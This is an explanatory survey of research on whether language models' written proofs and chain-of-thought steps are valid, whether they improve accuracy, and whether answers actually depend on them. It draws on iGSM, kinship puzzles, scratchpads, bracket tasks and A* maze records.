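Of the right answers, 68% had a valid proof (1,626 of 2,376), while 94% of the valid proofs came with the right answer (1,626 of 1,735). So at this level, a valid proof is good evidence that the answer is right, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that the proof is valid. When the proof was invalid, the model was still right 32% of the time, about twice the 15% it would get by always answering zero.

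### Why invalid proofs can look correct

Of the 750 invalid proofs that led to right answers, 366 had faults that a reader could find without looking at the problem. Most of the 366 didn't parse. In one case, the model used a capital U when it had defined only a lowercase u. The program found no arithmetic errors in any of the 750.

The other 384, just over half, pass every check that doesn't use the problem. They define every letter, and their sums are correct. In 377 of them, some step uses the wrong quantity, which only a comparison with the problem reveals. For example, one problem said that each stork had 7 more thalami than an owl had organs, but the model wrote a correct equation that added 7 to the number of the owl's cells.

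An error of this kind would normally spoil the answer, so it takes some luck for the proof to end up in this group. The 377 cases got there in four ways:

| What happened to the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The step still produced the right value | 234 |
| A wrong value was later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value affected later steps, but the answer still came out right | 20 |
| A wrong value was never used again | 4 |

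The owl belongs in the first row because its organs and its cells both numbered zero. In a zoo problem that illustrates the third row, the model calculated the number of animals in one park as 15 when it should have been 6. The problem defined the number of zebra paddocks in another park as 5 more than the number of animals, and the answer as 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the number of animals is, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

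Such coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because iGSM has only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. With larger numbers, many of these mistakes would have changed the answer and moved the output from the lower left cell to the lower right, so the 31.6% figure shouldn't be applied to other tasks. The more general result is that the mistakes were in choosing quantities rather than in calculating with them, and a reader who checks only the calculations will miss them.

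The size of the effect might also depend on how well the model was trained. Ye and colleagues, who designed iGSM, reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations had both the right answer and a correct proof, whereas Puduppully and colleagues reached 39.7% with the same recipe. But the share of right answers with valid proofs hardly changed between Puduppully and colleagues' training runs. It was 68% in two runs whose accuracies differed by more than ten points, and 71% in a run with twice as many training steps.

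### When a valid proof ends in a wrong answer

The 109 outputs in the upper right cell have proofs that pass the check but wrong answers. The answer should be right if every step is correct and the last one defines the quantity in the question. But the program only checks which quantities a step uses and whether the arithmetic is correct, so a proof can pass even if a step combines the quantities in the wrong way.

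One problem asked for the number of bones in a zoo's anteater area. The problem specified two geckos with 6 bones each, seven crocodiles with 0 and one lizard with 8, so the correct sum is 2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20. The model swapped the bone counts of the crocodiles and the lizard and calculated 2 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 68, which is 22 modulo 23. The proof passed because it used all six correct numbers and its arithmetic was correct.

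All 20 valid proofs with wrong answers at 15 operations are of this kind, and so are 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. They count as valid because of a gap in the checker's definition, and would be invalid if every step had to follow from the problem. The gap also affects the left column, because the checker would accept a step that combined its quantities wrongly but happened to produce the right number. The true share of right answers with invalid proofs could therefore be somewhat above 31.6%.

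One way to test a new checker is to read the outputs whose proofs it accepts but whose answers are wrong. In a task where a complete, valid proof can lead to only one answer, each of these outputs shows either a gap in the checker or a failure to copy the proof's result into the answer.

### Grading proofs in ordinary prose

Both programs depend on fixed sentence patterns and a complete record of the facts and rules. No such program exists for a proof in free prose, so a person or another model has to judge it.

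Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, in which people labelled errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Models trained only on whether their final answers were right gave wrong answers about as often as models trained on the quality of each step, but more of their right answers came from solutions with faulty steps.

Only experts can check proofs in advanced mathematics by reading them. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write Lean proofs for 100 algebra problems at the level of graduate courses and 100 at the level of doctoral exams. The best models solved 3% of the graduate-level problems within 64 attempts, and no model solved any of the doctoral-level problems.

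Most of the models first worked out a proof in ordinary language and then translated it into Lean. Mathematicians graded the ordinary-language proofs of four models and found them notably more accurate than the formal versions, even though the models had only one attempt per problem in ordinary language and 64 in Lean. The most common translation errors were references to nonexistent library theorems and poor command of Lean. A model's failure to produce a formal proof that passes is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning was wrong.

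Expert graders can be more lenient than a proof assistant, which might account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The larger problem is the amount of work, since 200 problems and four models produce up to 800 proofs to read. The problems are also difficult. Doctoral students and postdocs in algebra solved only 73% of the easier set and 21% of the harder one. Jiang and colleagues point out that the more advanced a proof is, the fewer people can check it, and that those people are slow and make mistakes. The scores are also out of date, since the test used models from 2025.

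### Using models as judges

Models are much cheaper graders. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, science questions, and questions that require facts from several documents. The solutions came from three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority score was used. A solution counted as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8.

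By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 55% for Llama-3-8B and 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B. In an example from Advani, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15 and writes that the result is 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model made two mistakes that cancelled out.

These percentages measure something different from Puduppully and colleagues' 31.6%, so they aren't directly comparable, though they look worse. Averaging the step scores gives a single error less weight in a longer solution. If one step is wrong and the rest are perfect, a four-step solution scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step one scores exactly 0.8 and passes. A strict checker would reject both. Averaging can also fail a solution that a strict checker would accept. Two partly flawed steps out of four bring the score down to 0.75,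 even if the flaws are only loose wording.

The judges' own mistakes are harder to allow for. On a sample of 500 steps, the three judges had a kappa of 0.657, which is fairly good on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa measures only agreement, so it doesn't reveal mistakes that all three judges make on the same kind of step.

Suppose a judge catches a share s of the flawed solutions and wrongly faults a share f of the sound ones. If t is the true share of flawed solutions, the judge will report

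> reported share = s · t + f · (1 − t), so t = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

If a judge catches 90% of flawed solutions and reports that 55% of all solutions are flawed, the true share depends on how often it wrongly faults sound ones. The true share is about 56% if it faults 10% of them and about 42% if it faults 30%. Correcting the reported figure requires estimates of both rates from solutions that experts have graded.

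Long proofs make this worse when the judge rejects a proof for a single faulted step. A judge that wrongly faults 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, accepts a fully valid nine-step proof only 63% of the time. The same calculation applies to a model that gets 5% of its own steps wrong, so a low score on long proofs can come from the judge's errors or the model's.

Advani also trained a small classifier to imitate the judges, which took about a hundredth of the time per solution. It flagged 87% of the solutions that the judges had called flawed, and the judges had also flagged 88% of the solutions it flagged. These figures measure agreement with the judges, so the classifier adds its own errors to theirs. Asking the small models to review their own solutions did not replace a separate judge. Self-review or an instruction to verify each step lowered the average step score in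 78% of the comparisons.

### Steps that a model writes but would reject

Self-review failed in small models, but a model may still be able to recognise its own errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 large models, released from late 2024 onwards, on writing, checking and repairing proofs. The proofs use a simple logical language whose rules fit into a short prompt, and a program can check every proof. Models often wrote steps that they rejected when shown the same inference by itself, and even some of the best models did this.

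Unlike the kinship checker, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker tolerates minor deviations in notation and looks for the first substantive error, so a typing mistake doesn't count the same as a false inference. With this check, they found that strong models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out.

Models with similar final-answer scores also differed widely when their proofs were checked. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems scored by final answer, GPT-4.1 got 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, they got 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. The two tests also differ in content, so proof checking may not be the only reason for the wider spread. These models are from 2025. By 2026, the leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest ones were still far from solved.

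The inconsistency suggests that model judges might do better if they were shown one step at a time instead of the whole proof. The iGSM results show that the step alone would not always be enough. A step that adds 7 to the owl's cells is a correct sum, so to find the mistake, the judge also needs the sentence of the problem that the step is supposed to use and the earlier definitions of the step's letters.

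## When writing a proof improves the answer

A model that makes many mistakes in its proofs might answer better without writing any. Gontier and colleagues tested this with a control model that writes "none" where the other models write a proof. On templated stories, the control tended to answer more accurately than all four kinds of proof-writing model, which they had not expected. They wrote in their slides, "Generating a proof makes it harder to extrapolate".

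Other researchers have found the opposite on other tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Whether a proof helps depends on how hard the answer is to produce directly, and on how well the model can write and use the proof.

### Why the control did so well

Gontier and colleagues suggest that the written proofs were often invalid and misled the model when it came to the answer. A short formula makes this precise. Let v be the share of outputs with a valid proof, r the share of right answers after a valid proof, and s the share of right answers after an invalid one. Then

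> accuracy with proofs = v · r + (1 − v) · s

Proofs improve the answers only if the proof-writing model's overall accuracy exceeds d, the accuracy of a model that answers directly. Suppose the proof-writing model is right 99% of the time after a valid proof (r) and 30% of the time after an invalid one (s). If the direct model is right 50% of the time, proofs improve accuracy when more than about 29% of them are valid. If the direct model is right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to about 87%.

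Two findings support the explanation. The models rarely wrote valid proofs outside the trained levels, so v was low there. When Gontier and colleagues put a correct proof in the prompt, every proof-trained model beat the control at levels 2 to 6, so the models could benefit from a good proof.

But bad proofs can't be the whole explanation. At level 3, the models trained on short forward proofs wrote valid proofs about 51% of the time but gave right answers only about 21% of the time, so r was at most 41%, even if every right answer followed a valid proof. These models failed largely because they didn't use the valid proofs they had written. The models trained on short backward proofs answered reliably at the same level, even though hardly any of their proofs were valid.

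A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Gontier and colleagues called the control's success "really worrying". The reviewer asked what the control was doing and whether it reasoned at all, and suggested looking at its attention patterns. The experiments measure only outputs, so they can't identify the "efficient internal reasoning strategies that are harder to interpret" that the paper's abstract attributes to transformers.

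A five-layer network might have enough layers for at least one method of answering without a written proof. It could combine neighbouring relations in pairs, all at once, reducing a chain of six relations to three, then two, then one. That takes three rounds, while a written proof takes five steps. This is only a sketch of why a direct answer is feasible, because some pairs of relations match no kinship rule and the network also has to identify which facts are neighbours.

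Gontier and colleagues trained a larger model on only one form of proof, short backward proofs, and the added size made little difference. The larger model, with 20 layers and 145 million parameters, had almost the same accuracy as the 2.5-million-parameter version and was no better than the small control.

On the crowd-written stories, pretraining GPT-2 helped the control and the model that wrote short backward proofs, but barely helped the one that wrote short forward proofs. So knowing ordinary English didn't make forward proofs useful. Gontier and colleagues report the control's lead over all the other models only for templated stories.

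### Explaining before answering in ordinary English

Explanations had already lowered accuracy in a very different task. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) used 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers paid crowd workers to explain the correct labels. For example, a sentence about an adult holding a stick contradicts one about an adult walking away empty-handed, and the explanation is that people hold sticks in their hands.

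A network that predicted only the label was right 84.01% of the time. Accuracy was about the same, at 83.96%, when the network predicted the label and then wrote an explanation. When the network wrote the explanation first, accuracy fell to 81.59% with a simple explanation generator and 81.71% with one that used attention.

The two versions differed in more than order. In the explanation-first version, a separate network predicted the label from the explanation, without seeing the two sentences. This network was right 96.83% of the time on explanations written by people, so most of the errors must have come from the generated explanations. Some explanations also don't determine a label. For example, "A woman is a person" can support either an implication or a contradiction, depending on the sentences.

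Schuff and colleagues ran a cleaner test of order on the same data, using GPT-2 models that had access to the sentences and their own earlier output. Accuracy was 89.70% with the label first and 87.89% with the explanation first. The gap is in the same direction as in the earlier test, but part of it could be chance, because the researchers mention repeated training runs only for their other models.

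The likely reason is that the label is much easier to produce than a correct explanation. Certain words predict the label, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", which appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and it got 66 of 100 labels right. A similar network wrote correct explanations for only about 7 of the same 100 pairs. In the formula, d is high and v is low, so writing a proof first can correct few labels and could make many wrong.

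The loss of accuracy came with better explanations. In small samples that the researchers graded by hand, about 35% of the label-first model's explanations were correct, compared with 64% for the better of the two explanation-first models. The training settings contributed to this difference, because the researchers selected the label-first model for the accuracy of its labels and the explanation-first models for their explanations.

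### Written steps add depth

The case for proofs is strongest when a task has many stages that depend on one another. An example is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. A person would follow the instructions one at a time and remember the current arrangement.

A transformer that answers immediately can't work through an arbitrarily long list this way. Each layer processes all positions simultaneously and passes its results to the next, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the previous result. Combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, as with the family relations, reduces the number of sequential steps, but 1,000 instructions still take ten rounds, and a long enough list will need more rounds than any given model has layers for.

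Writing out the intermediate steps removes the limit, because the model can write the arrangement that results from the first instruction, read it back as input and apply the second instruction to it. Each new token gets another pass through all the layers, and each step needs only a few layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this into a theorem. It uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length n of the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and may have any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate has at most two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Li and colleagues make the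 standard assumption that the reverse is false. Then:

Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot decide, for every n, whether n rearrangements of five objects return every object to where it started, unless they write intermediate steps. A number of written steps proportional to n is enough.

The first half holds even if the network's width grows polynomially with n and its precision in bits grows in proportion to log n. The second half needs only a width proportional to log n and a fixed precision.

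A broader theorem shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T(n) gates can solve, where T is a polynomial. It takes about T(n) written steps, computing one gate per token. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the earlier text, and the rest of the layer computes the output. Once the model writes that output, later gates can use it.

Part of the result needs no unproved assumption. If a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits, it can't solve the parity problem, which is to determine whether a long string of n zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, without intermediate steps. A number of steps proportional to log n doesn't help, because a shallow circuit can test all the polynomially many texts of that length in parallel. With n steps, parity is easy. A proof therefore has to grow with the problem to add the necessary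 depth.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on the cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. With steps, even models with few layers solved it.

The models that wrote steps also received more information in training, namely all the intermediate results. To test whether this explained their advantage, Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the same results at the positions of the input tokens without reading them back, which gave it the extra information but no extra depth. This group did well on short sums modulo 7, which a shallow network can compute in parallel. On the cup problem and two other serial tasks, the models that wrote their steps were always better, especially when they had few layers.

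The theorem only establishes that suitable parameters exist. It permits a different transformer for every input length and doesn't guarantee that training will find those parameters. It doesn't cover short inputs, so it doesn't conflict with the control's success on chains of six relations.

### Steps can make a task learnable

A model may have enough layers for a task and still fail to learn it from answers alone. Suppose that each training example has 20 random bits, and that the answer is 1 if an odd number of six particular bits are ones. The model has to find those six bits among 38,760 possible sets. A set with even one wrong bit predicts the answer correctly exactly half the time, so the model gets no sign when it is close.

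According to *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), when k of the n bits are relevant, the number of examples that standard gradient training needs for this kind of problem grows at least as fast as nᵏ. With six relevant bits, doubling the total from 20 to 40 multiplies this lower bound by 64.

Written steps divide the search into small parts. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to arrange them as a tree in which each step combines two bits or two earlier results. Each step has its own term in the training loss. To learn a first step in the example, the model must find one pair among 190, and it gets feedback on that pair whether or not it has learned the rest.

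The answers contain enough information, so the difficulty lies in the training method. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that an ordinary program can find the relevant bits from error-free answers by solving linear equations. If some answers are wrong at random, that method fails, and the best known algorithm is extremely slow when many bits matter. A written trace can make the problem tractable again, but mistakes in the trace carry over to later steps, so the last step can be wrong far more often than a new mistake occurs at any one step.

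These results concern hidden sets of bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the parity of all the bits, so there is no hidden set to find, and still derives a much better learning bound with steps than without them.

If steps help mainly during training, the finished model might not need to write them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that this is possible for hidden parities. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write the steps, and training then gradually removes them from the left until the model outputs the answer immediately. The network contains a component that distinguishes even sums from odd ones, so it could compute parities without steps from the start and needed them only to learn which bits to add.

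Nye and colleagues had less success with long addition. They took models that had learned to add with written steps and retrained them to answer directly, but found no significant benefit from the earlier training. This may be because they switched to direct answers without a gradual transition, or because the models needed the written steps to carry digits.

### Scratchpads in 2021

The same paper by Nye and colleagues gave early evidence that written steps can greatly improve a pretrained model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size solved new problems with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed without one.

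The table gives their results on two other tasks, as percentages of correct answers. The polynomials have a degree of at most three. For the human-written Python programs, a task counts as solved only if the model predicts the output for all three test inputs.

| Task and training | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8 | 50.7 |
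| Computer-generated Python, fine-tuned | 20 | 41.5 |
| Human-written Python, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| The same, plus 17,000 programs written by a model | 5.1 | 17.3 |

The fourth row is an exception, where direct answers solved twice as many test tasks as scratchpads, with only 374 training tasks. But scratchpads did better when each input was counted separately, at 24.6% compared with 22.0% for direct answers, so their disadvantage is less clear than the task count suggests.

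Nye and colleagues then had a language model write new programs, ran them to get correct traces, and trained on those as well. The scratchpad model's score more than tripled, while the direct model's fell by half. Adding two more datasets, one of single lines of code and one of programming-contest submissions, brought the scratchpad model to 26.6%. A trace contains many separate things to learn, such as how each line changes each variable, and a model gets little practice at most of them from a few hundred programs.

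The largest of these models had 137 billion parameters, so the experiments left open whether tiny models could benefit too.

### One million parameters are enough

Valle and Reid answered that question with their bracket puzzles. A string of nested brackets describes a tree, in which each pair of brackets is a child of the pair directly around it. In the first task, called deepest path, the model has to output the opening brackets on the way to the most deeply nested pair. In the second, it has to output the opening brackets of the largest group of siblings that have nothing inside them. Each string has 32 pairs, of four bracket types.

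The written steps follow a fixed procedure. To find the deepest path, each step copies the string and deletes the shallowest empty pair of brackets, until only one path remains. To find the largest group, each step removes outer brackets or deletes a smaller group.

Each task has 24 levels of difficulty, set by the depth of the tree or the size of the group. Valle and Reid kept some levels out of training and tested on those, in six patterns. Four patterns test interpolation by leaving out random levels, two blocks of levels, every other level or the middle levels. The other two test extrapolation by leaving out the highest or the lowest levels. The models had four layers and about a million parameters. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over ten training runs. In the dots control, a dot replaces each token of the steps.

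| Levels left out | Path: direct | Path: steps | Path: dots | Group: direct | Group: steps | Group: dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 | 95.4 | 9.8 | 91.7 | 97.8 | 30.3 |
| Two blocks | 94.6 | 98.7 | 5.4 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 44.5 |
| Every other | 98.5 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 88.4 | 97.7 | 36.4 |
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 4.3 | 85.8 | 97.1 | 29.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
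| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 11.3 |

On interpolation, the models with steps scored 95% to 99%, and the direct models scored 77% to 99%. The steps made the most difference across wide gaps between trained levels, and almost none when each missing level had a trained level on either side and the direct model already scored 98.5%.

When models were tested on levels left out of training, writing steps helped at the highest levels and hurt at the lowest. The shallowest trees have the longest traces because each deletion removes one pair. With 32 pairs, a path of depth 20 takes 12 deletions and a path of depth 5 takes 27. So when Valle and Reid left out the lowest levels, the models had to write far more steps than in any training example.

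Steps also helped models learn both tasks at once. With every other level left out, direct models fell to 62.7% on the deepest path and 74.4% on the largest group, while models with steps stayed at 98.6% and 94.5%. With the highest levels left out, steps no longer helped on the deepest path, where models with steps scored 43.0% and direct models scored 46.6%.

The dots were worse than answering directly in all twelve comparisons, so the extra tokens alone can't explain the benefit of the steps. The dots may have made results worse because their number still depended on the length of the original steps. To reach the answer in the usual place, the model had to write the right number of dots without content to guide it.

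### How position encodings can reverse the result

The favourable results depend on two changes to the training data. The first is the artificial gaps in the position numbering, mostly at the start of each step. The gaps matter because the models use rotary position encodings, which represent a token's position by rotating its vectors, and do badly at positions absent from training. Second, Valle and Reid deleted each step from the training traces with 15% probability, which taught the models to handle traces of varying length.

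Here is what these changes did on the deepest path with random levels left out:

| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct, ordinary positions | 88.9% |
| Direct, gaps in positions | 93.6% |
| All steps, ordinary positions | 59.8% |
| All steps, gaps in positions | 85.2% |
| Some steps deleted, ordinary positions | 94.4% |
| Some steps deleted, gaps in positions | 95.4% |

With complete steps and ordinary positions, writing the steps lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points. From that result alone, Valle and Reid would have concluded that steps hurt small models on this task. On the other task, which has shorter traces, writing steps raised accuracy from 84.1% to 98.1% even without either change.

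Gontier and colleagues used neither change in their work on the family puzzles. Their short training proofs came in only three lengths, and the control wrote almost nothing, so it was much less exposed to unfamiliar positions. The bracket results don't prove that the proof-writing models would have beaten the control with better training data, but they make it seem less likely that the 2020 result holds for small transformers in general.

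### Problems longer than those in training

A proof adds depth only if its length grows with the problem, but a longer problem then requires the model to write a longer text than it was trained on. All of Gontier and colleagues' models, including the control, had trouble at levels 7 to 10, and the proof-writing models had more trouble than the control.

The proof-writing models had to extrapolate to more unfamiliar positions than the control. In the templated format, an example with a short proof has about 160 words at level 6 and about 265 at level 10, a difference of about a hundred positions. Without a proof, the lengths are roughly 55 and 80 words, a difference of about 25. In a model such as GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, training never adjusts the vectors for positions that no training example reaches.

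Models have difficulty using a correct proof as well as writing one. Gontier and colleagues gave the models complete, correct proofs at levels 7 to 10, so the models only had to copy the relation into the answer. Accuracy on templated stories improved but still fell as the level rose. The researchers again attributed the decline to the relation's unfamiliar position. They proposed attention that doesn't depend on absolute position as a remedy, but didn't test it.

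A similar failure occurred in the bracket puzzles. When Valle and Reid left out the largest groups, 17% of the outputs had valid steps but a wrong answer, compared with at most 1.4% in every other pattern for that task. The correct answers in this pattern are longer than any in training. The model reduced the string correctly but failed to write out what was left.

Later work has improved accuracy on longer problems but hasn't solved them. Nye and colleagues trained scratchpad models on sums of up to eight digits. Larger models did better on nine and ten digits, while models without scratchpads failed completely. Valle and Reid combined position gaps with deleted steps, which raised accuracy at the highest levels from 43.5% to 66.7% on the deepest path and from 48.9% to 62.2% on the largest group.

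Training on a variety of depths also matters. When Valle and Reid trained direct models on strings of a single depth, accuracy was 99.8% at that depth and zero at other depths. Training at the length the model will be used on is more reliable than any of these methods, so it is the better choice when longer examples can be generated.

### Large models that reason anyway

The effect of written steps is hard to measure in a large current model, because the model may reason in writing even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Comparing those answers with answers to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning may therefore not show what the steps add.

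Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. They compared two kinds of direct answer in 36 models. For a requested answer, the prompt told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

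The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over forced answers (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5).

Qwen4-Max gave a long answer to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. If long answers benefit from reasoning as much as full step-by-step answers do, and short ones not at all, then only the remaining 21% can improve. The expected gain is then 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

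Stricter wording doesn't solve the problem. When Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models still gave long answers a third of the time. A model acting as judge found a real reasoning step in 68% of the long answers to the competition questions. Most of the others just added text, such as a repetition of the question.

Whether direct answers are requested or forced also affects which models seem to benefit most from writing steps. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the ranking of about one in five pairs of models. On the competition questions, models that were one point more accurate without steps gained about one point more from them when direct answers were forced, but almost nothing more when they were requested. Claims that reasoning mainly helps weaker models may therefore arise partly because stronger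 models reasoned even when asked to answer directly.

A forced answer resembles the no-proof control, since in both cases the model can't write steps before answering. But the control trained on 300,000 direct answers, while a large model that normally reasons may have little practice at answering immediately. Starting the model's reply for it and cutting the reply short can also disturb the model in other ways. The 16.0 points therefore measure how much this model loses when it can't write steps, which may be more than written steps would add to a model trained to answer directly. Ariel and colleagues accept that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, and recommend the one that matches how people will use the model.

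That choice is disappearing for some models. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

### Deciding for a particular task

Proofs are most likely to help when working in steps can fix what makes the direct answer poor. This is the case when the problem has too many dependent stages for the model's layers, or when the model can't learn the rule from answers alone. The model also needs enough examples to learn the steps, as the Python experiments showed, and the problems must be no longer than those it trained on.

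Writing a proof first helps little when a model that answers directly is already close to perfect, or when the difficulty isn't in the reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that written steps gave a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The steps mostly restate what the model has to find in the passages anyway.

Writing a proof makes the answer worse when the proof is harder to get right than the answer, as with the sentence pairs, or when the model must write more than it did in training. A proof written after the answer does not help. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a model told to lead with specifics gave a wrong answer first and then reasoned correctly, but the test used only one question.

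A researcher can tell which case applies by training a direct model on the same problems and measuring the four quantities in the formula at each level. If v is low at the trained levels, the model needs more training proofs or easier steps. If v is high there but drops at new levels, the training proofs probably cover too few lengths or positions. If v is high but r is low, the model writes good proofs but fails to read off the answer, as the short forward models did at level 3. In that case, a program can take the answer from the last step of the proof instead.

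## Testing whether the answer depends on the proof

A model that writes a proof before its answer doesn't have to use the proof to reach that answer. When a transformer predicts the answer, it can draw on every earlier position, including both the story and the proof. For Florence's problem, it could take "granddaughter" from the last proof step or work out the relation from the story, as the no-proof control does, and the output would look the same.

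### What dependence means

The answer depends on the proof if changing the proof changes the answer when the problem stays the same. The model gives an answer a with probability P(a | x, y), where x is the problem and y is the proof. If this probability is the same for every y, the answer does not depend on the proof.

Checking that a proof is valid doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a researcher edits the last step of Florence's short forward proof to conclude that she is Betty's niece. If a model then answers "niece", its answer depends on the proof, even though the proof is now invalid. Another model might still answer "granddaughter", in which case its answer doesn't depend on that step, even when the step is correct. Both models may have written the same valid proof before the edit.

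Deleting the proof tests whether the model can answer without it. Even a model that can answer without a proof may follow a wrong one, so substituting a wrong proof is a separate test.

The first step of a backward proof already states the answer. Editing that step may well change what the model writes after ANSWER, but this would show only that the model copies the relation. To test whether the steps produce the answer, a researcher has to edit a step that comes before the answer first appears.

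### Supplying a correct proof

When Gontier and colleagues put a correct proof in the prompt, the proof-trained models beat the no-proof control at levels 2 to 6. With crowd-written stories, these models also beat the control at levels 7 to 10.

The proof-trained models answered more accurately with a correct proof than with their own, so their answers depended on the proof to some extent. But accuracy still fell as the level rose, so on the harder problems the models often neither found the relation in the proof nor derived it from the story.

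A correct proof and the story lead to the same answer, so a right answer doesn't show which one the model used. A researcher could change the relation in the proof's last step, as in the "niece" example, so that the proof and the story lead to different answers. The researcher could then count how many of the model's answers match the story, how many match the proof and how many match neither.

Because the control answered so well without a proof, Gontier and colleagues warned that models that do write proofs may produce them separately from the computation behind the answer, which could give users "a false sense of explainability". The control shows that such a separation is possible. But it is a different model from the ones that write proofs, and the supplied-proof results are evidence against a complete separation in those models.

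### Training on records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on derivations that belonged to other problems. The task was to find a path from a start to a goal in a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells were walls. Each training sequence contained a record of the steps taken by A\*, a standard search algorithm, in place of a proof.

A\* keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the moves remaining, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It then explores the cell with the lowest total. The record has a "create" entry for each cell that A\* puts on the list and a "close" entry for each cell it has explored. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates, the number of moves from the start and the estimate of the moves remaining.

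A checker replays the search from the record. It rejects the record if the search enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent or closes a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects the record if the search leads to a different path from the model's answer.

The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. There were two training sets, one of Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and one of grids with randomly placed walls. For each set, one model was trained on the correct records and another on swapped records, where each maze was paired with the record of a different maze from the same set. Every sequence still began with a maze and ended with a correct path through it. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. The caves are open spaces with loops, and neither training set contained any.

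| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Wilson | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Wilson | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

A model trained on Wilson mazes and their paths, without records, solved 10.0% of new Wilson mazes. Training on records therefore helped a lot, even when the records described the wrong maze. The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, so they must have found their paths from the description of the maze.

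Why the swapped records helped is less clear. They still contain general information about mazes, such as which coordinates are adjacent, and they give the model much more text to learn from. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise consistency. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, they varied the share of records they swapped. As that share increased, accuracy fell and then rose, matching or exceeding the original level when all records were swapped. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to ignore records that are always irrelevant, whereas records in a mixture are sometimes useful and sometimes misleading.

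These results show that a model can reach high accuracy without correct records, but not that a model trained on correct records ignores them. Testing that would require giving such a model a record from a different maze and seeing whether its path changes.

### Better answers without better records

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the same models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The table shows the results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on. Validity is the percentage of solved mazes with a valid record.

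| Model | Solved, before | Solved, after | Validity, before | Validity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct records | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped records | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct records | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
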